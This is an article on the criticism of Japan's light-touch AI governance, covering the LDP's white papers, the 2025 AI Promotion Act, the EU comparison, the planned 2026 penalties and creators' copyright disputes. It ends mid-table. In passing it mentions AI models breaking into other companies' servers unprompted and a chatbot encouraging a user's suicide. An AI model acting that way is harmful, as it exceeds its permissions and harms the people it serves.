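# Criticism of the Liberal Democratic Party's light-touch approach to AI governance in Japan

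## What the party proposed and how Japan's AI law differs from the EU's

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through official guidelines and through statutes that predate today's chatbots. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed the country for most of the time since 1955, developed much of this policy in a party committee on digital affairs and then brought it into government. The policy, usually called a light-touch approach, relies on soft law and existing statutes and adds new hard law only where its proponents think it necessary. Soft law means guidelines, codes and official advice that carry no legal penalty, while hard law means legal duties that the state can enforce through orders, fines or criminal penalties.

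The approach shaped Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, the national parliament, passed in May 2025 without penalties. Scholars, civil society groups, creators and foreign observers have criticised the party, the government or the law itself, and LDP politicians have answered some of these critics. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

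### The digital headquarters

The party committee, the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society ("digital headquarters" for short), is not a government office. The title page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists it under the party's Policy Research Council, with a subcommittee for AI and web3 (internet services that run on blockchains). It cannot issue rules or spend public money, so its influence depends on submitting papers to people who can.

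A project team inside the headquarters drafts a white paper, the Policy Research Council approves it, and the lawmakers deliver it in person to the prime minister or another minister. *AI web3 White Paper*, in nishio's online notes, records that the AI and web3 teams submitted their papers at the prime minister's official residence on a 9 May during Fumio Kishida's premiership. On 21 May 2026 the headquarters gave a broader proposal to the digital minister, Matsumoto, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). The proposal's central concept was "responsible agile governance". Agile governance, a common idea in Japanese policy, is the view that the state should continually revise the rules for a fast-changing technology rather than fix them in detail by statute.

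Takuya Hirai, who became Japan's first digital minister in 2021, led the party's digital headquarters for a long time and was its head when the party delivered its proposals to Kishida. Masaaki Taira chaired the AI project team, then served 386 days as digital minister. His term ended on 21 October 2025, the date of the farewell press conference outlined in the Digital Agency's *平大臣退任記者会見(令和7年10月21日)* (2025). He was therefore in the cabinet when the AI Promotion Act passed, and by May 2026 he was again explaining party policy, as a former minister. PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026) quotes him in its headline: "When I create a PT [project team], it almost becomes national policy." A press release is weak evidence for such a large claim, though the 2024 papers partly support it.

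According to nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, Akihisa Shiozaki was the executive director of the same AI team in 2023. He has since joined the government. On 27 November 2026, as state minister at the Cabinet Office (a post just below full minister), he addressed a working group of the panel that outlined the penalties bill.

### Two white papers and a draft law

The AI team published its first white paper in April 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. In it, the team called for a national AI strategy, with stronger research and wider use of AI in government and business. Assessing its own work a year later, the team described the paper as "the Big Bang of AI in Japan" and reported that the government had carried out, or was carrying out, most of its recommendations.

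Binding regulation entered the discussion in February 2024, when a working group of volunteers from the project team drew up a concept paper, dated 16 February, for a law tentatively titled the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". It proposed binding rules for large foundation models, general-purpose systems that companies train on huge amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the concept paper as one of two strong signs that Japan was heading for regulation. The other was a May 2024 recommendation from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team, which also called for new rules for such models.

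The Liberal Democratic Party's second white paper, *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), came between those two documents, on 11 April 2024. In it, the project team set the goal of making Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country", meaning the country that understands AI best and where people can most easily develop and use it. Much of the programme concerned capacity. The team wanted the state to supply data to developers, back start-ups, support data centres, expand a public computing cloud and begin work on an AI-capable successor to the Fugaku supercomputer.

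On safety, the team proposed "soft law and minimum necessary hard law", starting from voluntary action by companies. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under the AI Guidelines for Business, a government handbook without legal force. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that evaluates AI models and prepares safety guidance, would be the country's centre for safety assessment. The team also wanted the government to decide on measures against AI-made disinformation by the end of that summer, including possible changes to the rules.

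The LDP's light-touch approach still included binding rules in the spring of 2024, but in a narrower form. The team asked the government to draw on the February concept and write the minimum necessary legal framework for models with extremely high risks.

### Why the government retreated from binding rules

The AI Policy Study Group, a panel under the government's AI Strategy Council, dropped the proposal. The group met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses. The council and study group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (4 February 2025), favoured existing laws and voluntary measures. It proposed a new statute to strengthen coordination inside the government and let officials seek companies' cooperation.

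The panel's reasoning was mostly practical. It accepted that penalties let public bodies compel compliance, but said they may also hold back the industry they cover. Rules that affect citizens' rights also have to be clear, so officials need time to settle their scope. Soft law can keep pace with the technology, but it depends on companies' willingness to follow it. The panel also argued that Japanese firms take compliance so seriously that a new rule could make them more hesitant about research and services than the rule requires. It concluded that the state should legislate only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to deal with a risk.

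The panel also doubted that size was the right test. Other countries had tied duties to the computing power behind a model or to its number of users, but developers were already producing strong models that did not depend on scale. This reasoning contradicted the February 2024 concept, which had singled out large models.

Habuka's explanation is more political. By the end of 2024, American voters had re-elected Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and did so on the first day of his new term. In Europe, the Draghi report on competitiveness had added to worries that the EU had regulated too much. In Japan, the LDP lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, leaving a divided Diet in which ambitious bills were hard to pass. Habuka's CSIS paper also cites the limits of existing methods for assessing the safety of advanced models.

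It is hard to say how much the American repeal influenced the panel. The panel mentioned it in its survey of foreign law, but argued for soft law on the basis of flexibility and the behaviour of Japanese firms. DeepSeek, the cheap and capable Chinese model that caused alarm in January 2025, had little effect on the report because the panel had already released a draft for public comment.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

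The statute that followed has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. The Diet approved it on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Its formal purpose is to promote AI research and use for the benefit of citizens' lives and the economy. The government's English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), sets out the basic principles in Article 3:

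- AI policy should follow the country's existing laws on science and on the digital society.
- Japan should keep its own capacity to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, for security as well as economic reasons.
- The state should promote AI as a whole, from basic research to everyday use.
- Because misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, the state must take measures such as ensuring transparency.
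- Japan should seek a leading role in international cooperation.

Articles 19 to 24 create an AI strategy headquarters in the cabinet, a separate body from the party's digital headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopts. It may request documents and explanations from public bodies, but it may only ask private companies for cooperation, and only when it finds a particular need.

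Under Article 7, companies that develop, sell or use AI are to "endeavor" to raise efficiency and create new industries, but they "must cooperate" with national and local measures. This duty to cooperate is worded more firmly than the one for universities and citizens, who need only endeavor to cooperate. Companies face no sanction for refusing, however, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, classes the duty as non-binding in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, as does Habuka in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. The study group had argued that even a duty without a penalty can discipline companies once it is in a statute.

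Article 16 is the closest the law comes to a supervisory power. It directs the government to gather information on AI trends, analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on those findings, officials give guidance, advice and information to companies and others, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not let the government order a company to hand over documents, change a model or withdraw it.

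Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the Diet in early 2025 that the coming legislation would let the government issue guidance first and take stronger steps if guidance proved insufficient. Article 16 explicitly provides only for guidance and does not mention publishing company names. Japanese news outlets nonetheless reported that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers this a possible deterrent in a business culture that prizes reputation.

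A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it sees the need, but sets no deadline. In a later CSIS paper, Habuka interprets the whole Act as agile governance in legal form, a cycle of planning, action, checking and correction in which later amendment is part of the design.

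### The older laws that still apply

Although the Act has no penalties, AI companies are still subject to other laws. A firm that mishandles personal data can face penalties under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Copyright law also applies, although its Article 30-4 permits many uses of works for AI training without the owner's consent. Road vehicle and product liability laws apply if a self-driving car malfunctions, and labour and anti-discrimination laws apply if an employer relies on a biased hiring system.

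The study group matched 14 kinds of AI risk with such statutes. It also cited real criminal cases, including a computer virus written with generative AI and a fraud that used AI-generated women to obtain money. Many of the criminal provisions apply to the person who misuses a system, not its developer. For the risk that a user becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and takes their own life, the group could list only the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, a framework law for prevention policy. It entered "none" for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level ability across many tasks.

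### The comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. It covers both the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them, but excludes military and national security uses. Japan's Act has no risk levels. Its definition of AI includes any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and Article 7 applies to every business that uses such technology. The Japanese law therefore covers many companies and requires little of each, while most of the EU law's burden falls on a smaller group.

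The EU law bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Japan's Act bans no practices, though the Penal Code and child pornography law already apply to some sexual deepfakes.

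The EU and Japan differ most on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The EU requires providers of these systems to set up risk and quality management, write technical documentation, ensure transparency and allow for human oversight. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business recommend many of the same processes, but companies are not legally required to follow them. According to Habuka, a missed procedure can trigger enforcement in the EU, while enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred.

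The EU law has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their providers must prepare technical documentation and disclose information about training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. This category includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's repealed order. Japan's Act has no computing threshold and no separate duties for general-purpose models.

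Japan's Act imposes no fines, whereas EU fines run from €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%, depending on the breach.

Some of the European duties are not yet in force, however. In May 2026 the EU's lawmakers adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules and added the ninth ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

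| Date | EU rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; penalties, except fines on providers of those models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; start of enforcement | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 | In force |
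| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed |

One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until December 2027, a company that sells CV-sorting software will face no high-risk duties under the EU law, just as it faces none under Japan's. The two laws already differ in practice for developers of the largest models, because the EU's duties for them are in force and enforcement has begun.

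## The objection that a law without penalties cannot protect people

Critics of the light-touch approach argue that a government which can only advise AI companies cannot protect people from those that ignore its advice. The argument has three premises: some companies will not cooperate voluntarily, existing laws leave gaps, and binding duties would close those gaps without unacceptable drawbacks. Critics differ in which premise they emphasize and in whether they fault the government or the statute. In May 2026, the LDP's own digital headquarters conceded much of the first two premises.

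### Companies that refuse to cooperate

The government deliberately left penalties out of the 2025 bill. According to Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025), officials said that January that the bill would contain neither penalties nor improvement orders. Instead, the government would investigate malicious uses of AI that existing laws did not cover, such as some cyberattacks, frauds and cases of discrimination. It would then advise the company concerned and could publish its name.

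*Shimbun Akahata*, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, attacked the same choice in a later policy in *生成AI規制骨抜き* (2026) ("Generative AI rules gutted"). On 18 August 2026, a government panel of experts had approved principles meant to make generative AI companies more transparent. The principles have no legal force and no penalties, and the newspaper complained that the government had neglected the protection of rights.

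The best evidence that some companies will refuse to cooperate comes from a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act, which recorded in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with officials' inquiries under Article 16. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported this from the group's published outline, which does not identify the businesses or the inquiries. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether such refusals are common or whether they concerned anything serious.

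Article 16 has been of some use. One member told the group's first meeting, on 28 October, that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others, and that the time might have come to require certain disclosures by law. The minutes do not name the speakers, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) notes. The Liberal Democratic Party reported in its 2026 white paper that foreign operators had made some improvements after requests from the government or the party, and gave the example of a video generator whose output resembled famous Japanese works. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026*, a short commercial brief and a weak source, dates the first use of the Act against companies to January 2026, over sexual deepfakes.

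Some commercial lawyers think "hands-off" is the wrong description of Japan's approach. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warns companies against assuming that they can do nothing because there is no hard law. Only Article 7 of the Act effectively addresses businesses, but two sets of official guidelines set out what the government expects of them. Those guidelines can also acquire some legal weight indirectly. According to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a company that follows them may be better placed if an AI-related problem leads to scrutiny of its directors' duties. This puts real pressure on a Japanese company with a Japanese board, but probably much less on developers in California or Hangzhou, which are the companies that worry the critics most.

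### What existing laws miss

The usual defence of the Act is that criminal law, privacy law and the laws for particular industries already cover most harms. 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024) doubted that these laws covered the most capable models. In the slides of their February 2024 concept paper, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, they set existing laws beside the chain of developers, providers and users, and asked whether "frontier" models needed legislation of their own. Four practising lawyers and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, wrote the paper. Three of the five, including Ikegai, sat on the 2026 working group.

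Members of that group described two gaps. Industry laws govern conduct close to the point of use, so no comparable rules apply while a company is developing or experimenting with a model. Article 16 is also written for cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, and one member asked whether officials could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm.

The second gap matters more because it concerns the main advantage that defenders claim for the Japanese system, that the state acts on harm and not on missed paperwork. Acting after harm works tolerably well for a biased hiring tool, since a court can examine the decision and award compensation, but it works badly for an attack on a power grid. The LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 made much the same point in the white paper, which said that, given the speed of the technology, Japan should reconsider its habit of starting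 legislative work only after a serious accident.

Public opinion gives the critics some support, and the figures come from the government's own case for the bill. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, a one-page summary, reproduces these results from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG:

| Country | Think AI needs regulation | Think current rules and laws make AI safe to use |
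|---|---|---|
| Japan | 77% | 13% |
| United States | 67% | 30% |
| Germany | 65% | 39% |
| China | 56% | 74% |

Officials presented these numbers alongside evidence of slow adoption, with only 9% of individuals in Japan using generative AI, against 46% in the United States and 56% in China. They concluded that Japan needed a new law to promote innovation and deal with risks. A critic can fairly reply that a statute without sanctions is an odd response when 77% of the public want regulation. But KPMG carried out the survey two years before the Act passed, and "regulation" can mean many things. The figures show that people in Japan distrusted the old rules, but do not measure support for fines or opinion of the Act.

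### Whether binding duties are worth their cost

The third premise is the hardest to establish. In December 2024, the study group warned in general terms that regulation could obstruct innovation, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). Members of the 2026 working group had more specific worries. They were concerned that a company may hold back from useful work if it cannot tell whether a duty applies to it, and that if Japan cannot enforce its rules abroad, they will burden domestic companies much more than foreign competitors.

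Critics often respond by comparing Japan's law with the EU's. The White & Case lawyers 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues (2026), in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, contrast the EU's wide duties and heavy fines with the Japanese law, which provides only for a national plan and basic measures. The technology journalist Hamza Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, describes Japan before the planned revision as "the most permissive major economy on AI regulation".

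The comparison is strongest for the largest general-purpose models. The EU's duties for them already apply, and a provider that breaches them can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The comparison is much weaker for recruitment software and credit scoring, because the EU has postponed those rules. The delay partly supports the Japanese fear that broad duties are slow and expensive to put into practice. The European record therefore favours a narrow version of the third premise, in which the state imposes binding duties on the few companies with the most capable models and leaves most others alone.

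By mid-2026 some of the government's advisers on deregulation were also asking for more than looser rules. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, seven members of its regulatory reform council (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026) called for the "modernisation" of regulation. This meant continually reviewing rules and moving from detailed specifications to required results, but also adding or tightening rules where the risk justified it, and strengthening enforcement to keep competition fair.

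Japan's privacy law is an example of such a bargain. On 10 July 2026 the Diet passed a revision that eased restrictions on using personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The government's bill had limited the easing to compiling statistics and introduced fines for businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reported in April. The privacy law also applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in Japan while selling to them, as PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains. The government was thus willing to add penalties to the privacy law while loosening its rules, although it had kept penalties out of its AI law.

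### The party's argument for "designing trust"

The LDP's fullest reply to this objection is in *AI White Paper 2.0*, released on 19 May 2026. The paper is a collective party document, so its arguments should not be credited to Hirai or Taira personally.

The subcommittee argued that the choice between more and less regulation had become too crude. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can injure people and damage property and national security. The subcommittee thought regulation alone could not make such systems safe, so it wanted to "design trust" by combining rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations, audits and guardrails, and with better understanding of AI among users. It also said developers should build in safety from the start rather than add it after something has gone wrong.

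This does not fully answer the critics. A company that declines to answer the government's questions is unlikely to submit to its audits, and user education does nothing about such a company. The subcommittee seems to have recognised the problem, because it went on to recommend that the Cabinet Office examine "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" against bad-faith operators that ignore requests under Article 16. It reasoned that in an emergency Japan should not have less information than the United States, Europe and China, whose authorities have broad powers under their AI-related laws. The subcommittee also revived a 2024 idea that operators of AI that is particularly important as social infrastructure might have to report on their safety arrangements.

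MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) highlighted the possible fines at the time, so the party was publicly considering penalties six months before the government outlined its bill.

Akihisa Shiozaki used similar language when he opened the working group's first meeting as state minister, speaking for the government rather than the party. He told the members that the government would review the whole body of AI-related law, and that a "flat" debate about tightening or loosening regulation was no longer adequate.

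### How the planned penalties would work

The government had committed itself to "active and constant review" of the Act in its national AI plan of 14 July 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi repeated the promise on 9 November at a conference on AI security hosted by the French government. The working group saw a first draft two days later and an outline on 18 November, and the parent panel presented its version on 27 November. The scheme has these steps:

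1. **Coverage.** The duties would apply to providers of AI services powerful enough to play a central part in causing serious harm. A service must also have a certain amount of use in Japan, and foreign services count. The group wants to consider exempting specialised low-risk services, and it is wary of putting the same duties on companies that merely build another firm's model into a product.
2. **Risks.** The group chose cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.
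3. **Safety duty.** Providers would have to take measures against those risks.
4. **Reporting.** They would have to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
5. **Recommendation and order.** If officials found the safety measures inadequate, they would first recommend changes and then order them.
6. **Penalty.** A provider that defied an order or broke the reporting duty would face punishment.

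IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026) relayed an early Kyodo news agency report that the stated aim of the penalties under consideration was to let the government act against malicious companies that refuse to talk. A later Kyodo report, also relayed by IT之家, described the safety duty in more detail. Companies would have to make their systems refuse questions about cyberattack methods or building biological weapons, and stop them from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. People who merely use AI would not face penalties.

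The working group called these penalties "indirect" because a provider is not punished for having poor safeguards unless it also fails to comply with government demands. In one passage the group attached penalties to ignoring a recommendation, but its list of provisions mentions only orders and the reporting duty. Kyodo also reported that an order comes before any punishment.

The group has not yet decided how to measure capability. American state laws such as California's use a computing threshold ten times the EU's, but one member shared the study group's doubts about size as a measure and wanted capability tests as well. The outline of 18 November also did not set the type or size of the penalties. Faisal reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies. Neither Jiji's report of 27 November nor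 the Kyodo account gives a maximum, so these figures are best treated as unconfirmed. If they are right, the largest fine would be below California's maximum of $1 million and far below the EU's.

### A foreign company that ignores an inquiry

Suppose an overseas company offers a powerful general-purpose model to many people in Japan, and criminals appear to have used it to break into hospital networks. The Cabinet Office writes to ask what safeguards the company has, but the company does not reply.

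Under the present Act, the company has breached Article 7, which requires it to cooperate, but the breach has no legal consequence. Officials can write again, offer advice under Article 16 and perhaps tell the public what has happened. The police can pursue the hackers. But nobody can use the Act to make the company explain or improve its safeguards.

Under the draft, the company could face a penalty for not answering the request, because answering would be a legal duty. If it answered and its safeguards were poor, it would receive a recommendation, then an order, and then a penalty if it disobeyed. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no office or assets in Japan. Members of the working group asked for rules that bind foreign companies in practice, but the outline of 18 November establishes only that the law should cover them.

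The result is different if the inquiry concerns sexual deepfakes or a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide, because the working group did not select either risk. Under the outline, officials would still rely on Article 16, and the company could still ignore them without penalty.

### Cyberattacks or critics

The draft gives critics much of what they wanted for the most powerful systems: a binding safety duty, compulsory answers to official questions, and coverage of foreign providers. It rejects their broader demands. The working group considered a single law for all AI risks "not appropriate" and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting AI. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties for dangerous conduct, but the outline rules out direct penalties. It would not give legal force to the transparency principles that *Shimbun Akahata* attacked,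 or create European-style duties for recruitment and credit scoring.

Cyberattacks seem to explain the timing and the choice of risks. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government was already revising its barely six-month-old national AI plan in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, a model that can find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* also cites rising AI-assisted attacks as background to the November bill, and reports that the bill's drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

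The government chose to punish companies that refuse to report or obey. If hackers had been its only concern, it could have punished weak safeguards directly. Its choice is what one would expect after some companies had declined to answer under Article 16, and it is close to what the LDP's subcommittee had recommended in May. Arguments for enforcement from inside the system, including the 2024 concept paper, probably influenced the design more than the opposition or the press did.

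## Creators' objections to AI training and imitation

Creators have to rely mainly on the Copyright Act, and Article 30-4 gives AI developers wide freedom to copy other people's work. The penalties the government outlined in November 2026 concern cyberattacks and other large-scale dangers, so they would not help an illustrator whose drawings a company used to train an image generator.

Creators object to AI training without consent or payment, outputs that copy their works or characters, and the imitation of performers' voices and likenesses. Japanese law treats these complaints differently, though critics often don't distinguish between them. It permits much unlicensed training, forbids many outputs that copy existing works, and leaves voice imitation largely to rules outside copyright.

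### What Article 30-4 permits

In *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the copyright scholar Ueno dates Japan's exception for text and data mining to 2009. A 2018 revision gave Article 30-4 its present wording. *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025), from the patent attorneys' association JPAA, quotes the article, which lets people use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it.

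Whether copying requires permission depends on its purpose. Someone who copies a manga to read it enjoys the expression, but a developer who copies a million pages only so that software can extract statistical patterns does not. The developer therefore generally needs no permission and owes no fee.

The permission does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of its use. Neither this exception nor the idea of enjoyment is easy to apply to a system built to make new pictures. According to Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the government did not want to wait for court rulings to accumulate, so an expert council began work on an official interpretation in July 2023. National Law Review's *Japan’s New Draft Guidelines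 on AI and Copyright* (2024) reported that the draft drew nearly 25,000 public comments. The final version, the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", came out under the Agency for Cultural Affairs on 15 March 2024. It is guidance, so a court could interpret the article differently.

### One artist or a million

On the agency's reading, a company that downloads hundreds of millions of pictures from the open web to train a general image model is doing ordinary data analysis, and the artists have no right to refuse or to be paid. The company does need permission to copy a database that its owner sells for AI training, because the copying destroys the owner's market.

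The agency's later teaching material, which the university computing association AXIES reproduces, lists cases that fall outside Article 30-4. One is training on a particular creator's works to generate that creator's "creative expressions", as when someone gives an existing model extra training on 300 drawings by a single illustrator so that it will draw as she does. Another is deliberately overtraining a model so that it produces near-copies of its training data. In these cases the developer wants people to enjoy the original expression, so the training itself needs permission.

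Copyright still does not fully protect the illustrator, because it covers concrete expression and not general style. She has a good argument if the developer wants the model to reproduce her recurring figures and compositions, but probably a poor one if he wants only soft colours and thin outlines, even if she loses commissions as a result. He will say he was aiming for style, so a court would have to judge his aim from the training set and the model's output.

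### Training without consent or payment

News publishers have made this complaint for years. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* records their "severe concerns" about Article 30-4 and presents the 2024 interpretation as a response. In its 2024 white paper, the LDP's AI project team praised officials for clarifying the law without changing it. The team also welcomed a plan to protect creators through a mix of law, technology and contracts, and its main proposals were to publicise the guidance and encourage dialogue among those involved.

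On 21 April 2026 the newspaper publishers' association told a government panel that lawsuits, robots.txt and contracts were not working (minutes in 内閣官房, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）*, 2026). It said that lawsuits over single infringements cannot keep up with systems that generate text instantly and in bulk, and that publishers struggle to gather evidence. Publishers use robots.txt, a file that tells automated data collectors (crawlers) to stay away, but the association said some companies ignore it, hide their crawlers' names or obtain the articles through another firm. It added that a company that can collect articles for free has little reason to sign a contract.

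The last of these points is the hardest for the party to answer. Dialogue does not lead AI developers to pay licence fees when they already have the material they need. Individual artists have even less bargaining power. According to one submission that officials read out at the same meeting, many creators had closed or moved their social media accounts or deleted posts to keep their work out of training sets.

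By May 2026 the LDP had moved some way towards the publishers' position. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the party's AI subcommittee still defended generative AI as a help to understaffed studios, and warned that a lasting "copyright holders vs. AI operators" fight would hollow out both industries. But it wanted the state to help build a licensing market, with model contracts, shared data systems and technical trials of ways to divide payments. These measures would help rights holders who are willing to license, but would not oblige developers to buy licences that Article 30-4 makes unnecessary.

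### Sora 2 and copied characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, which makes videos from written prompts, on 30 September 2025. On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body for Japanese publishers and studios, sent OpenAI a written request. CODA wrote on behalf of 36 companies, according to GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*.

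CODA (2025) said that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on that content. It asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to members' complaints about outputs. It also objected to OpenAI's reported policy of excluding works only when their owners asked. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a later chance to object does not remove liability.

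That argument is strong for outputs. If a video reproduces a protected character, it does not matter that the studio had not objected beforehand. The argument is weaker for training, where Article 30-4 often removes the need for permission. At the April 2026 hearing, CODA said that foreign companies were interpreting the article too broadly and that training is itself unlawful when enjoyment is any part of the purpose. This follows the agency's reading, but CODA would still have to prove OpenAI's purpose, and lifelike outputs are only indirect evidence of it.

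The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies, rejected this kind of inference at the same hearing. It said that a model stores numerical patterns, not its training files, so a resemblance more likely comes from features that many sources share than from one copied work. This argument only partly holds for a famous character. A recognisable likeness is unlikely to be chance, although the model may have learned it from thousands of fan drawings and clips rather than from the studio's own files.

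Pressure without legal force seems to have had some effect, since the LDP subcommittee's white paper reported improvements, though it did not describe them. CODA told the April hearing that it had been in talks with OpenAI throughout, and compared itself to a Little League team facing a Major League one. It feared that American developers would soon refuse to deal with it at all.

The AI Promotion Act had at most a background role. Particle.news' *Japan's Entertainment Giants Demand OpenAI Stop Using Their Works*, an aggregator's summary and so a weak source, reports that officials warned they might use the Act to investigate. In May 2026 the LDP subcommittee was still urging the Cabinet Office to make active use of the Act. It said officials should ask services that frequently generate infringing outputs to prevent such outputs and report on their training data, and should then issue guidance.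 This suggests that officials had not already done so thoroughly over Sora 2.

A foreign company changed its conduct without an order, which defenders of the light-touch approach can cite in its favor, but 36 large companies had backed the complaint and the government had taken an interest. A manga artist acting alone would have to sue. The subcommittee described Japan's record of such litigation as thin and asked officials to find out what stops rights holders from enforcing their rights. The government's intellectual property plan of June 2026 took up stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement, according to *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026).

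### Voices

A voice is not a work protected by copyright, so a company that uses a synthetic copy of a voice actor's voice to read a new script may not have copied any protected expression. The actor may instead have to rely on the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity.

The LDP subcommittee wanted ministries to publicise that generating and publishing an imitation of a performer's voice may infringe this right "in certain cases". The wording is cautious. The right probably helps stars most, because their voices alone can sell products. An actor known only to casting directors would have more trouble proving a loss. The subcommittee also asked the ministries to keep discussing whether voices need new hard law, but it made no such proposal about Article 30-4.

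### The code on training data

To win a copyright case over an AI output, a creator generally has to show that the output is similar to their work and derives from it. CODA told the panel that creators find it extremely difficult to prove derivation, because only the developer knows what is in the training data. The government responded with a voluntary code on intellectual property and transparency, based on the aims of the AI Promotion Act. It released a draft in December 2025, revised it in August 2026 and adopted it on 25 August, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026).

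The code works by "comply or explain", a method borrowed from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. Foreign companies are covered if people in Japan can use their services. The August draft set out three principles:

| Principle | Who can use it | What the company discloses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | An outline of its models, types of training data, crawlers and safeguards for intellectual property | No forced disclosure of trade secrets or security information |
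| 2 | Rights holders who are taking or preparing legal action, and their lawyers | Whether its training data include a given web address | Covers addresses, not individual works |
| 3 | Users whose AI output resembles someone else's content | Whether its training data include an address where that content appears | Users must promise not to use the answer to bring legal proceedings |

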